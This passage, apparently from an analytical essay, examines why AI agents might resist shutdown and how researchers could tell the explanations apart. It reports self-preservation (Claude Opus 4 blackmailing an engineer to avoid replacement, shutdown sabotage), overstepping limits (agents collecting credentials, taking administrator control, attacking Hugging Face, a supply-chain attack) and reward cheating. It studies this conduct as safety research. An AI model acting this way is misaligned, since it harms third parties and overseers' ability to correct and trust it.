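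Those results suggest that the behavior depends heavily on the setting and that developers can reduce it. They are weaker evidence that the setting was rare. OpenAI admits that it can't ensure every task in its huge training runs is solvable, and it wants persistent models because they are useful. The agents had built message boards before July, and Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have improvised them too. The conditions also reinforced one another, because impossible tasks gave persistent agents a reason to look for help, which is how they found the board.

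Anderson suggests in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that such incidents may become serious quickly because agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group, and many instances can misbehave in the same way at the same time. Anderson also suggests that rogue groups may tend to adopt ambitious goals. The incident gives some support for this. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Making the group more capable is a goal with no obvious end, unlike a test, which ends when the agent submits its answer.

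This is the strongest reason to take Cotra's view seriously even though no agent is known to have resisted shutdown. Agents that didn't mind losing their own runs might still have objected if they had learned OpenAI was about to end the whole project. They would have had a shared goal, a way to communicate, and experience of working together, and several had shown they would make sacrifices for the group.

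But Cotra's estimate measures progress mainly by the scale of the cooperation, the ambition of the agents' goals and how far they were willing to deceive, and less by whether they wanted to keep running. A hidden deployment of the kind Cotra describes would have to conceal itself from people and survive their attempts to remove it. These agents left their plans in readable transcripts, and the main group fell apart when its coordinators stopped running. Cotra acknowledges that they were not trying very hard to be sneaky, and thinks they easily could have if they had been concerned with human investigators instead of a scorer. They may have had the ability, but whether future agents will have the motive depends on where it would come from, and the incident provides little evidence about that.

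## Where a drive to survive could come from: evolution, human writing or reward

Animals try to stay alive because natural selection favored ancestors that did. Language models did not evolve this way, so some researchers see no reason to expect them to have a survival instinct. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made this case in a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, and the psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar argument.

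### The evolution objection

Zador and LeCun regard intelligence as a means of reaching goals that have to come from somewhere else. Animals got their goals from evolution, which built a drive to survive into the nervous system. They compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

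Zador and LeCun's argument is a good one against assuming that models will start wanting to survive once they are intelligent enough, but it rules out only one source of that wish. They say that an AI system's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, which assumes that people choose those goals. Developers choose a language model's training text and rewards rather than writing its goals directly, and the model may learn things from either that nobody intended.

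One reply to the objection is that survival is useful for almost any other goal. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry is unconvinced because the argument relies on disputed assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. The argument fits the tests in which models resisted shutdown until they had finished a task and then complied, but it doesn't easily explain why models used blackmail when their replacement would have had the same priorities.

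### Selection among AI systems

A different reply is that AI systems may yet go through natural selection of their own. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that selection can happen without genes, as long as there is variation, some way for traits to carry over from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI development could meet these conditions, since companies build many systems and copy the designs that succeed.

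Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will weaken safety measures, so selection will largely determine which agents become common. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law," so it will tend to do better. Agents that persuade their overseers never to deactivate them will also tend to last longer.

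Selection can favor agents that stay in use even if they don't want anything. Suppose a company offers two versions of an assistant, and the first is better at talking customers out of cancelling. If the first keeps 95 percent of its customers each month and the second keeps 90 percent, then after a year the first still has 54 percent of its original customers and the second has 28 percent. A company that looked only at those figures would base its next model on the first.

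Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine* that the selection of AI systems resembles domestication more than evolution in the wild. People decide which systems to copy and can favor obedient ones, as breeders did with dogs. Even a fiercely competitive market wouldn't necessarily favor selfish systems if customers wanted docile ones.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which systems reproduce, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment determines this. But breeding may not be safe either, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Farmers have bred animals for traits, such as higher milk yield in cows, that don't affect people's ability to control the animals' reproduction, but developers select AI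 systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system escape control.

Developers also apply selection pressure when they test models for shutdown resistance and retrain those that show it. This may partly explain why recent models resist less. But a test that detects only obvious resistance would also favor models that hide their resistance.

For now, the selection argument is mostly a forecast. Müller and colleagues write that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. The historian Yuval Noah Harari went further in a speech at Davos in January 2026, saying that recent years had shown "that AI agents can acquire the will to survive." Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) quotes the speech skeptically and compares such accounts to ghost stories told around a campfire. The tests don't support Harari's statement either, since most of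 the resistance observed in them has simpler explanations. But the stories may still matter, because language models are trained on text that includes them.

### Knowing game theory, using it and wanting to survive

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including textbooks on game theory, novels about people facing death, and essays predicting that AI systems will resist shutdown. For this training to lead a model to conspire to survive, the model would have to do three separate things: learn the theory, apply it in its own decisions, and aim to keep running.

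Game theory can't supply the last of these. It helps players get what they want when other players want something else, but it takes their wants as given. In the resistance game described earlier, the payoff of 4 that each agent got if they prevented a shutdown together was an assumption. For an agent that put no value on staying on, that payoff would be 0, and the agent would have no reason to resist, however much game theory it knew.

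Knowledge of game theory could still make agents more dangerous if they had a motive from somewhere else. How much more dangerous depends on whether they use that knowledge, which researchers have studied mainly with the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### How models play when the end is near

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models cooperate more when further rounds are more likely, as theory predicts. They ran seven tournaments in which models played one another and simple programs, such as one that copies its opponent's last move. The game had a fixed chance of ending after every round. The researchers told each model this chance and instructed it to maximize its total score.

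The game used the same payoffs as the earlier example of two agents that review each other's work. The second and third columns of the table use the formulas from that example. These formulas assume that the other player punishes a single betrayal forever, and they leave out the tournaments' limit of 30 rounds. The last two columns give the share of moves on which each model cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Value of always cooperating | Value of defecting now | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
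|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini almost stopped cooperating when the game was likely to end immediately, which is close to the best strategy in theory. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more in those conditions, when cooperation was least rewarding. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, but the difference between cooperation rates of 2 and 96 percent is unlikely to be due to chance.

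These tournaments also illustrate selection without a wish to survive. Every player began with the same number of copies, and after each phase a program gave more copies to the higher-scoring strategies. In the tournament with the 75 percent chance of ending, Gemini went from 2 copies to 16 out of 24, while GPT-4o mini died out. Gemini's instructions were about its score, and its copies multiplied because of a rule the researchers applied afterward.

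Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models were reasoning and not just repeating their training data. The random endings made it hard to look up a correct answer, and the published literature contains few games against other language models. The models' written explanations also often discussed how long the game might last and what kind of opponent they faced. This is reasonable evidence that the models weren't just copying particular games. They may still have drawn on the literature, since any textbook on the subject explains that cooperation is more worthwhile when the game is likely to last a long time. But GPT-4o mini did the opposite, even though it must have been trained on many of the same textbooks.

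Newer models differ just as much. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, by Felipe Affonso, covers 25 models and 38 games. In most of the games, the models were told that there would be exactly ten rounds. Affonso labeled the options with arbitrary letters so that words such as "cooperate" wouldn't give the models a hint.

Backward induction predicts that players will defect in every round, but between 10 and 20 percent of people typically still cooperate in the last one. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round 57 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half of the time through round nine but never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round.

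This matters for the earlier argument that developers could undermine cooperation between agents by announcing when they will shut them down. The announcement might work on agents that played like Gemini 3 Pro, but only at the very end. It would have much less effect on agents that played like Claude Opus 4.6, which often cooperated even when nobody could punish them for defecting. However, the games may not show how agents would respond to a shutdown, because none of these players had any reason to think that it would stop running after round ten.

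A model can react to an ending only if it knows about it. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models exchanged messages while playing 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers told them which round they were on but not how many there would be. Cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 percent through the last round.

Several studies also find that models react strongly to betrayal. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites a study by Akata and colleagues, among others, as evidence that both language models and people find it hard to restore trust after a betrayal. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 84 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated, but only 0.3 percent of the time after its opponent had defected. A group of such agents could stop cooperating after one mistake.

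Models that know the theory can also fail to use it, particularly when they need to act differently from their own copies. In *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), 11 agents repeatedly chose between two sides, and the less popular side won each time. A lone agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than ten running on a weaker model. When six of the eleven ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, they tended to choose the same side and did worse than the weaker agents. The researchers then gave each agent a private random number, which it could have used like a coin toss to choose a side, but few of the agents' choices followed the number. The experiment was small, but it suggests that copies that can't talk to each other could have trouble with any plan that needs them to act differently.

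None of these studies isolates the effect of writing on game theory. Researchers would have to remove it from a model's training text, or add more of it, and compare the resulting models' behavior. Affonso suggests that models are similarly good at competitive games because they all learned from similar mathematical and logical text, and that they differ in cooperation because each company trains its models differently afterward. The results fit this account. Cooperation fell from 50 to 1.5 percent of moves over several generations of OpenAI's small models, while it rose from 8 to 57 percent in Google's models, and it seems unlikely that writing on game theory changed in opposite directions for the two companies. But Affonso compared finished models, and acknowledges that such comparisons can't identify the cause.

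### Changing what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the equivalent experiment for writing about AI. They trained four versions of a language model from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. Each version had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

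The team trained the first version on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out nearly all discussion of AI, along with unfavorable descriptions of other intelligent nonhuman beings. The filter flagged about 9 percent of the text, which the team replaced with more of the remaining text. They trained the third version on the ordinary text plus invented documents in which AI systems behaved badly. For the fourth, they instead added invented documents in which AI systems faced similar situations and behaved well. The invented documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction, and made up about 1 percent of the training text.

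The team then gave each model 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning it went against what the model's developers would want. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own values to preserve "continuity of purpose across AI generations." Other situations involve deception, gaining power or avoiding shutdown.

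The team based about two thirds of the questions on articles and similar material, and wrote the invented documents to match those questions. It based the rest on textbooks and wrote no matching documents, to see whether any effect would carry over to situations the models hadn't read about. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in training | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
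|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

This is direct evidence that writing about AI can change a model's choices, because the team controlled the text and kept nearly everything else the same. The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad examples harm. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45 and 51 percent are both close to guessing. The bad examples also made no difference on questions without matching documents.

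The filtered model is stronger evidence that existing writing about AI does harm, since it chose the misaligned action less often on both sets of questions. But the filter also removed favorable and neutral writing, so the result doesn't show that frightening stories were responsible. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had probably learned little about the issues the questions raised. It may have just chosen whichever answer sounded nicer.

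Some of the effects lasted through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. They also found that adding bad examples near the end of pretraining, instead of throughout, could produce a lasting increase in misaligned behavior.

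Choosing an answer is very different from resisting a shutdown. These models weren't capable enough to work as agents, and the rates combine self-preservation with many other kinds of misbehavior. The later training didn't include the reinforcement learning on difficult tasks that leading companies now use. Training was also too expensive for the team to train each version more than once and see how much the results vary by chance.

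The filter also left in the rest of human literature, including what people have written about their own fear of death. If a model learns to protect itself by imitating human characters, removing stories about AI would not prevent that. It would be difficult to test this by removing all the text in which people try to stay alive, because hardly any fiction or history would remain.

### Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail

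In the best-known case of apparent self-preservation, Claude Opus 4 threatened an engineer to avoid being replaced. Anthropic said the original cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026).

In its more careful technical account, Anthropic began with three possible explanations. Its safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behavior. Other training, such as programming, might have had a harmful side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Anthropic now thinks the gap was largely responsible. At the time, almost all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the blackmail test the model worked as an agent with tools. According to Anthropic, the model treated the test as the opening of a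 dramatic story and continued it the way it predicted an AI character would behave, a prediction most likely based on science fiction.

In a similar test, where a model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This would make sense if safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves but had less effect on its idea of AI systems in general. A settled wish to protect itself would explain the result less well, because that wish shouldn't depend on the model's name in the story.

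Anthropic also trained experimental models on new fiction in which AI characters behaved well. Some of the stories showed characters with good "mental health," who could set boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations. The stories weren't about blackmail or anything close to the test, but a large collection of them, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

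But a remedy can work without showing what caused the problem. Anthropic added good stories without removing bad ones. It also trained the model on conversations in which it gave users thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas. This worked very well, even though the conversations contained no stories about AI and the model itself faced no dilemma. If both stories and advice can reduce blackmail, the success of the stories isn't strong evidence that stories caused the blackmail.

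Anthropic's case against the other two explanations also has a weak point. Misbehavior fell during reinforcement learning even in models that had not been trained on the new documents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that rewards weren't the source. But the experiment used only training tasks meant to make models less harmful, so it provides little evidence about whether rewards for finishing long programming jobs might increase misbehavior.

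Another experiment supports the broader claim that what a model is trained on early affects what it learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a set of principles before the usual safety training. Two models given the same safety training could end up with different values, depending on which principles their documents had discussed. Stories about AI might therefore influence a model's behavior indirectly, by changing what it learns from later examples.

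### What rewards can teach

Reinforcement learning could produce shutdown resistance even without human writing about survival. Imagine that 100 agents meet an obstacle during a training task, such as a missing file or a notice to stop. Eighty give up and get no reward. Twenty get around the obstacle, and 15 of these finish the task and get the reward. Training then makes agents more likely to get around obstacles, whether the obstacle is an accident or a person's decision. An agent that learned this too broadly could resist shutdown in order to finish its task, even if it had no concept of death and no interest in running afterwards.

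OpenAI found real examples of the first part of this process when it investigated the July 2026 incident. It used AI to review the written reasoning and actions in millions of past runs, including the training of the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got access to the original, copied it and received the reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site offered no way to do so. The agent took administrator control of its computer, changed the time and also received the reward. Cheating became more common over the training runs that OpenAI examined, and unauthorized probing of computer systems increased over one of them.

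The review also suggests where the agents' habit of contacting one another came from. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams, using a collaboration tool that lets an agent start other agents and exchange information with them. In rare cases, agents began to communicate during training without the tool. Typically, an agent would leave a note in a shared system as a reminder to itself or to test something. Another agent would find the note, work out that others were present and reply. OpenAI believes that the agents first generalized this behavior from training with the tool, where cooperating with other agents helps, and that rewards then reinforced it.

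During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but its more serious forms, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. Agents seem to have learned to do more with the contact they had, since the overall rate should also have risen if training had simply made the model communicate more. This is consistent with rewards favoring useful exchanges over idle ones, but the model was also becoming more capable during the run, and a more capable model might share more valuable data even if rewards didn't specifically encourage it.

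OpenAI did all of this after the fact. It knew what it was looking for, and it didn't train a second model without the collaboration tool to see whether the habit would still appear. Its explanation is plausible, especially since it found cases where the bad behavior led directly to the reward, but the investigation provides weaker causal evidence than a controlled comparison would. The investigation concerns cheating, probing and communication, which could all help agents resist a shutdown, but an agent can learn them all without wanting to survive.

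### Comparing the explanations

The best causal evidence is for writing about AI, because researchers have changed it and measured the result. But those experiments mostly measured small models' answers to questions or larger models' behavior in fictional scenarios. The evidence about rewards comes from one of the most capable models of its time and from things agents actually did, but nobody has tested the cause by changing the rewards and retraining the model. Tests in which models stopped resisting once their task was done support the idea that models resist shutdown because survival is useful for finishing tasks, but they don't show how the models came to care so much about finishing. Selection among AI systems has the least direct evidence, and none of the studies described here gives causal evidence about writing on game theory.

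Writing and rewards may also work together. Pretraining could give a model several ideas of what an AI system does when someone threatens to switch it off, and later rewards could make some of them more likely. Fixing the writing wouldn't necessarily fix the effects of the rewards, or vice versa. Anthropic says that its documents and stories would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encouraged cheating. Tice and colleagues likewise found that reading about well-behaved AI did not stop their models from behaving worse in general after training on a narrow kind of bad behavior.

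The two sources would affect cooperation between agents differently. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so models from rival companies could share an attitude to shutdown that came from stories, even if the models had never been in contact. This is close to Carlsmith's worry about AI systems with similar values. Habits learned from rewards would depend more on each company's training tasks and would be most alike in copies of the same model. Such copies might be very good at finding one another and sharing work, as OpenAI's agents were, without having any drive to avoid shutdown.

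## Which observations would tell the explanations apart

An agent that disables its own off switch might want to survive, but it might also be trying to finish a task, acting out a story or misreading its orders. It might object to destroying something valuable, or be loyal to other agents. These explanations call for different remedies, but most acts of sabotage fit several. To tell them apart, researchers need situations in which the explanations predict different behavior.

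### Six explanations and what they predict

The table shows what an agent should do in five such situations if a single explanation were entirely correct.

| Explanation | Its task is already finished | Instructions explicitly put shutdown first | The peer facing shutdown is a rival | The threatened item is not an AI | Saving the group would end its own run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General wish to survive | Still resists | Resists if the wish is strong enough | Lets the shutdown go ahead | Doesn't protect it | Refuses |
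| Survival as a means to the task | Complies | Usually complies | Saves it only if the task needs it | Saves it only if the task needs it | Refuses, unless this helps the task |
| Imitation of fictional or human characters | Resists if the character would | Resists if the story calls for defiance | Depends on the story | Protects what the character would value | May choose a heroic sacrifice |
| Unclear instructions | Complies | Complies | Treats it like any other peer | Makes the same mistakes as with an AI | No consistent choice |
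| Aversion to harming others or destroying valuable things | May object to deletion, but not to a routine stop | May refuse openly | Still protects it | Protects it if it is valuable | May accept |
| Loyalty to a group | Resists if the group is at risk | Resists if the loyalty is strong enough | Protects it if it belongs to the group | Doesn't protect it | Accepts |

Testing whether models resist shutdown when they have no task left helps separate a wish to survive from a drive to finish the task, since a drive to finish would no longer give them a reason to resist. In the DeepMind math test, models complied every time when no task was left, which counts against a strong wish to survive.

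Tests that threaten something other than an AI help distinguish loyalty to AI systems from a broader aversion to harm. When a human employee's job was at risk in the replication of the peer tests, models protected the human about as often as they protected an AI peer.

A wish to survive also can't easily explain why an agent would give up its own run for others, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. But several of them thought they had little chance of passing anyway. Offering the same choice to an agent that expected to pass would be more revealing. The prediction about rivals is the least tested, since the peers in the rescue tests never threatened to take the agent's place.

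Combinations of results are more informative than single ones. Suppose an agent ends its own run to rescue a rival AI but lets a valuable database disappear. Loyalty to AI systems predicts this combination. If the agent also rescues the database, aversion to destruction fits better.

Imitation could explain either pattern, because there is a character for almost any behavior. To test this explanation, researchers have to say in advance which character they expect the model to imitate. For example, they could predict that an agent given the same task and stop order will resist shutdown more often when its instructions call it a starship's computer than when they call it an accounting program.

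Obedience can also be misleading. Biyani and colleagues point out that their test begins when the stop order arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never giving one would count as fully compliant. The agents they tested had only the goals in their prompts, and an agent that had acquired its own goal in training might resist more.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change a belief. If $W$ means that a model has a general wish to survive and $S$ means that it sabotages a shutdown, then

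$$P(W \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(S \mid W)\,P(W) + P(S \mid \text{not } W)\,P(\text{not } W)}$$

Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has such a wish. The table shows what the researcher should believe after one run of a test.

| Observation | Probability if the model has the wish | Probability if it doesn't | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
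| Sabotage under unclear instructions | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% |
| Sabotage under explicit instructions, with no task left | 0.6 | 0.05 | 57% |
| Compliance under unclear instructions | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Compliance under explicit instructions, with no task left | 0.4 | 0.95 | 4% |

After sabotage under unclear instructions, the probability that the model has the wish is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.54), or about 13 percent. The belief hardly changes because a model without the wish would often sabotage too. After sabotage with explicit instructions and no task left, the probability is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.045), or about 57 percent. Sabotage is less common in this test whether or not the model has the wish, but a model with the wish is 12 times as likely to do it as one without.

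Running the unclear test again doesn't solve the problem, because if confusing wording caused the first act of sabotage, it probably caused the later ones too. A researcher who treated ten acts as independent evidence would wrongly raise their belief to about 66 percent.

The figure of 0.05 is also open to challenge because it depends on the assumption that models without a wish to survive rarely sabotage a shutdown in the clear test. Suppose instead that there is a 20 percent chance that the model imitates fictional AI systems, and that such a model would sabotage the shutdown in 40 percent of runs. The other explanations share the remaining 70 percent and predict no sabotage. After one act of sabotage, there is a 43 percent chance that the model has a general wish to survive and a 57 percent chance that it is imitating fictional AI systems. The clear test rules out confusion and unfinished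 work, but the researcher would need a different test to rule out imitation.

### Leading scenarios and striking stories

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that much of the evidence on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of goals that people don't want, is too weak to support strong claims either way. It compares this evidence with the evidence from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted another chimpanzee's signs, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting them.

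Summerfield and colleagues argued that scheming research relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked proper controls, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described models in language that assumed beliefs and desires. They did not deny that AI systems might scheme, and they noted that some studies already had good controls.

Their most useful suggestion for shutdown tests is to keep the conflicting instructions but replace the shutdown with something harmless. Suppose a model is instructed to recommend one dessert, then learns that another is better. If it wavers between them, nobody concludes that it is dangerous. A model told both to finish its math problems and to allow a shutdown may be wavering in the same way. If the model disobeyed equally often in both cases, the conflicting instructions would be enough to explain why it disobeyed.

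A scenario can also steer a model toward the behavior researchers are looking for. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Aengus Lynch, the lead author of Anthropic's blackmail study, described how the team closed off harmless options. For instance, if a model planned to email the chief executive, the team added that the executive was on a plane. Lynch said the model could still accept being replaced. But if such pressure raised the rate of sabotage among models without a wish to survive from 5 to 50 percent in the clear test, one act of sabotage would raise the researcher's belief from 10 percent to only about 12 percent.

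Striking stories can mislead in a similar way, because people seldom report the runs in which nothing happened. Suppose a team runs the clear test 50 times and publicizes one act of sabotage. A model that sabotages 5 percent of runs for some other reason has a 92 percent chance of doing so at least once in 50 runs, so the story should raise the belief from 10 percent to only about 11 percent.

Details also get lost in retelling. Summerfield and colleagues discuss the well-known story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get past a test meant to block bots. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

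Some researchers whose work the paper discussed objected. Ryan Greenblatt, the lead author of a study that Summerfield and colleagues praised for its controls, told Transformer that it felt as if his team was "getting lumped in" with weaker work. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the blackmail study, wrote that the team had prominently described it as a stress test rather than normal use. Sören Mindermann, a co-author of that study, wanted more rigor but thought the field would still need fast, exploratory work. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne found the paper's main recommendations hard to dispute and suspected that people mostly disagreed about how widely the criticisms applied.

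One contrived case can show that a model can blackmail someone, which is worth knowing even if nobody understands why it did so. The same case is much weaker evidence that the model wants to survive.

### When a model recognizes the test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness by asking 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

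This shows that models can recognize a test when asked, but not that they consider whether they are in one while working. Summerfield and colleagues had made a related objection to an earlier study of this kind, writing that a program that can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors.

Counting how often models mention a test doesn't settle the question either. Li and colleagues treat this count as a lower bound on how often models recognize a test, because a model can recognize one without writing that down. They also note that a model may behave badly in a test because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

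Suppose that, in the clear test from the invented example, a model that wants to survive recognizes the test 80 percent of the time and then always complies. It would sabotage 12 percent of runs instead of 60. One compliant run would then lower the researcher's belief that the model wants to survive from 10 percent to about 9, rather than to 4.

More realistic tests can help tell the explanations apart. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each of their transcripts came from a test. For the recordings of real programmers' sessions, the average estimate rose from 0.43 before the stop order to 0.79 after it. The rise was smaller when the order came late in a session, perhaps because the judging models had seen more ordinary work by then. Even after the order, these sessions looked about as real as genuine sessions from a separate collection, which averaged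 0.81. Recordings from the two standard benchmarks averaged above 0.9 even before the order. But the models being tested may have noticed clues that the judging models missed.

A model may also notice that a situation is artificial without knowing what the researchers want to measure. Aditya and Gerson call this simulation awareness in *Why did my model do that*, and consider it less of a problem because the model doesn't know which behavior would pass. In one of their experiments, a model behaved almost identically whether or not it had mentioned that it might be in a test. In Anthropic's blackmail study, however, models that thought the situation was real used blackmail more often. Researchers therefore need to check the effect of awareness separately in each test.

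### The reasons a model gives

A model's written reasoning can suggest why it resisted, but it can also omit the real cause. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which a hint changed models' answers, but the models did not always mention the hint. Sometimes agents give no reason. When Biyani and colleagues gave agents no way to verify stop orders, in 77 percent of the disobedient responses the agents kept working without refusing or asking to postpone.

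Aditya and Gerson therefore use written reasoning to form hypotheses, then test them by changing the situation. In their main example, the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email to investors. Among the company's files, it found a legal review saying that the main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi added a warning to the email in 65 percent of runs, but in none when the legal review contained nothing troubling.

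Removing the ethical content from the file reduced the rate to 35 percent, about three times the effect of any other single change. Yet Kimi gave another reason more often than ethics. Kimi disclosed the problem in 88 percent of emails to the company's board, but only 23 percent of those to a regulator and 11 percent to landlords. A purely ethical motive should have produced more similar rates, so the recipient's financial stake in the company probably mattered too.

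Some causes had no visible effect until the researchers removed stronger ones. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but after several other changes it lowered the rate from 18 to 13 percent. Similarly, in shutdown tests, a strong drive to finish a task could hide a weak tendency to preserve itself in an AI agent. Researchers would need to remove the task, the ambiguity and the threatened peer both separately and together.

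It can be hard to tell what a change to a test alters. Removing the warning "you will never run again" from Palisade's math test takes away a threat to the model, but it also makes the situation less dramatic, so a fall in resistance would fit both a wish to survive and imitation. Aditya and Gerson recommend combining several methods whose errors are unlikely to be related.

A model's supposed history can also affect its behavior. Aditya and Gerson traced one case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to the model staying consistent with earlier behavior that the researchers had made up for it. Similarly, in shutdown tests that start partway through a recorded transcript, a model might keep working partly because the transcript shows it has been working all along. Researchers could check by giving it a history in which it had already stopped once when told to.

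*Model Incrimination* uses six practice environments to develop methods for these investigations. It starts from the same problem, that an action can look malicious even if the model was only confused.

### Training text, model internals and real incidents

Removing text about AI from a model's training data could help separate imitation from reasoning about a task. When Tice and colleagues removed most of this text, their models gave fewer misaligned answers, but those models only answered questions. A stronger experiment would be to train capable agents with and without the text, then try to shut them down during a task and after it.

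If resistance comes from imitating stories about AI, removing those stories from the training data should reduce it in both situations. If agents resist because they work out that they can't finish a task once they are off, removing the stories should make little difference during the task. The agents would still need to know what a shutdown is, since otherwise they might comply only because they didn't understand the order.

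Researchers can also study activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They might look for a pattern that appears when a model faces its own deletion but not when someone merely cancels its task. If suppressing the pattern stopped the model's resistance without making it worse at its work, that would be good evidence that the pattern helps cause the resistance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a similar 2025 study by Hua and colleagues, in which changing a model's activations made it act less as if it were being tested.

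Explaining a particular action from activations is harder, and for now they are more useful for checking an explanation than for finding one. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found unexpected behavior by language models and edited the prompts to see what would change it. They then asked AI agents to predict the results. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript. The prompt's format can also produce a misleading signal, so a detector that seemed to find fear of shutdown might be responding to the layout of a shutdown notice. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that matching internal patterns to everyday ideas such as beliefs and desires is too fragile without careful tests of behavior.

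Real incidents avoid the problem of invented stories, but their causes can be hard to establish afterwards. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR called for independent investigations into the motives behind serious misbehavior and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An outside investigation then found that nearly all the agents it checked had joined the attack partly to learn about the scorer or gain access to it. But Wijk and colleagues say it didn't cover whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how the behavior arose in training.

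Investigators can learn more if they can still run the model. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests that July took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examines why one model, Claude Mythos 5, pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on. Investigators could replay a case like this and tell the model that its target is real and unconnected to the test. If the model then attacked less often, it had probably thought the target was fictional, but that explanation would be less likely if the rate stayed the same.

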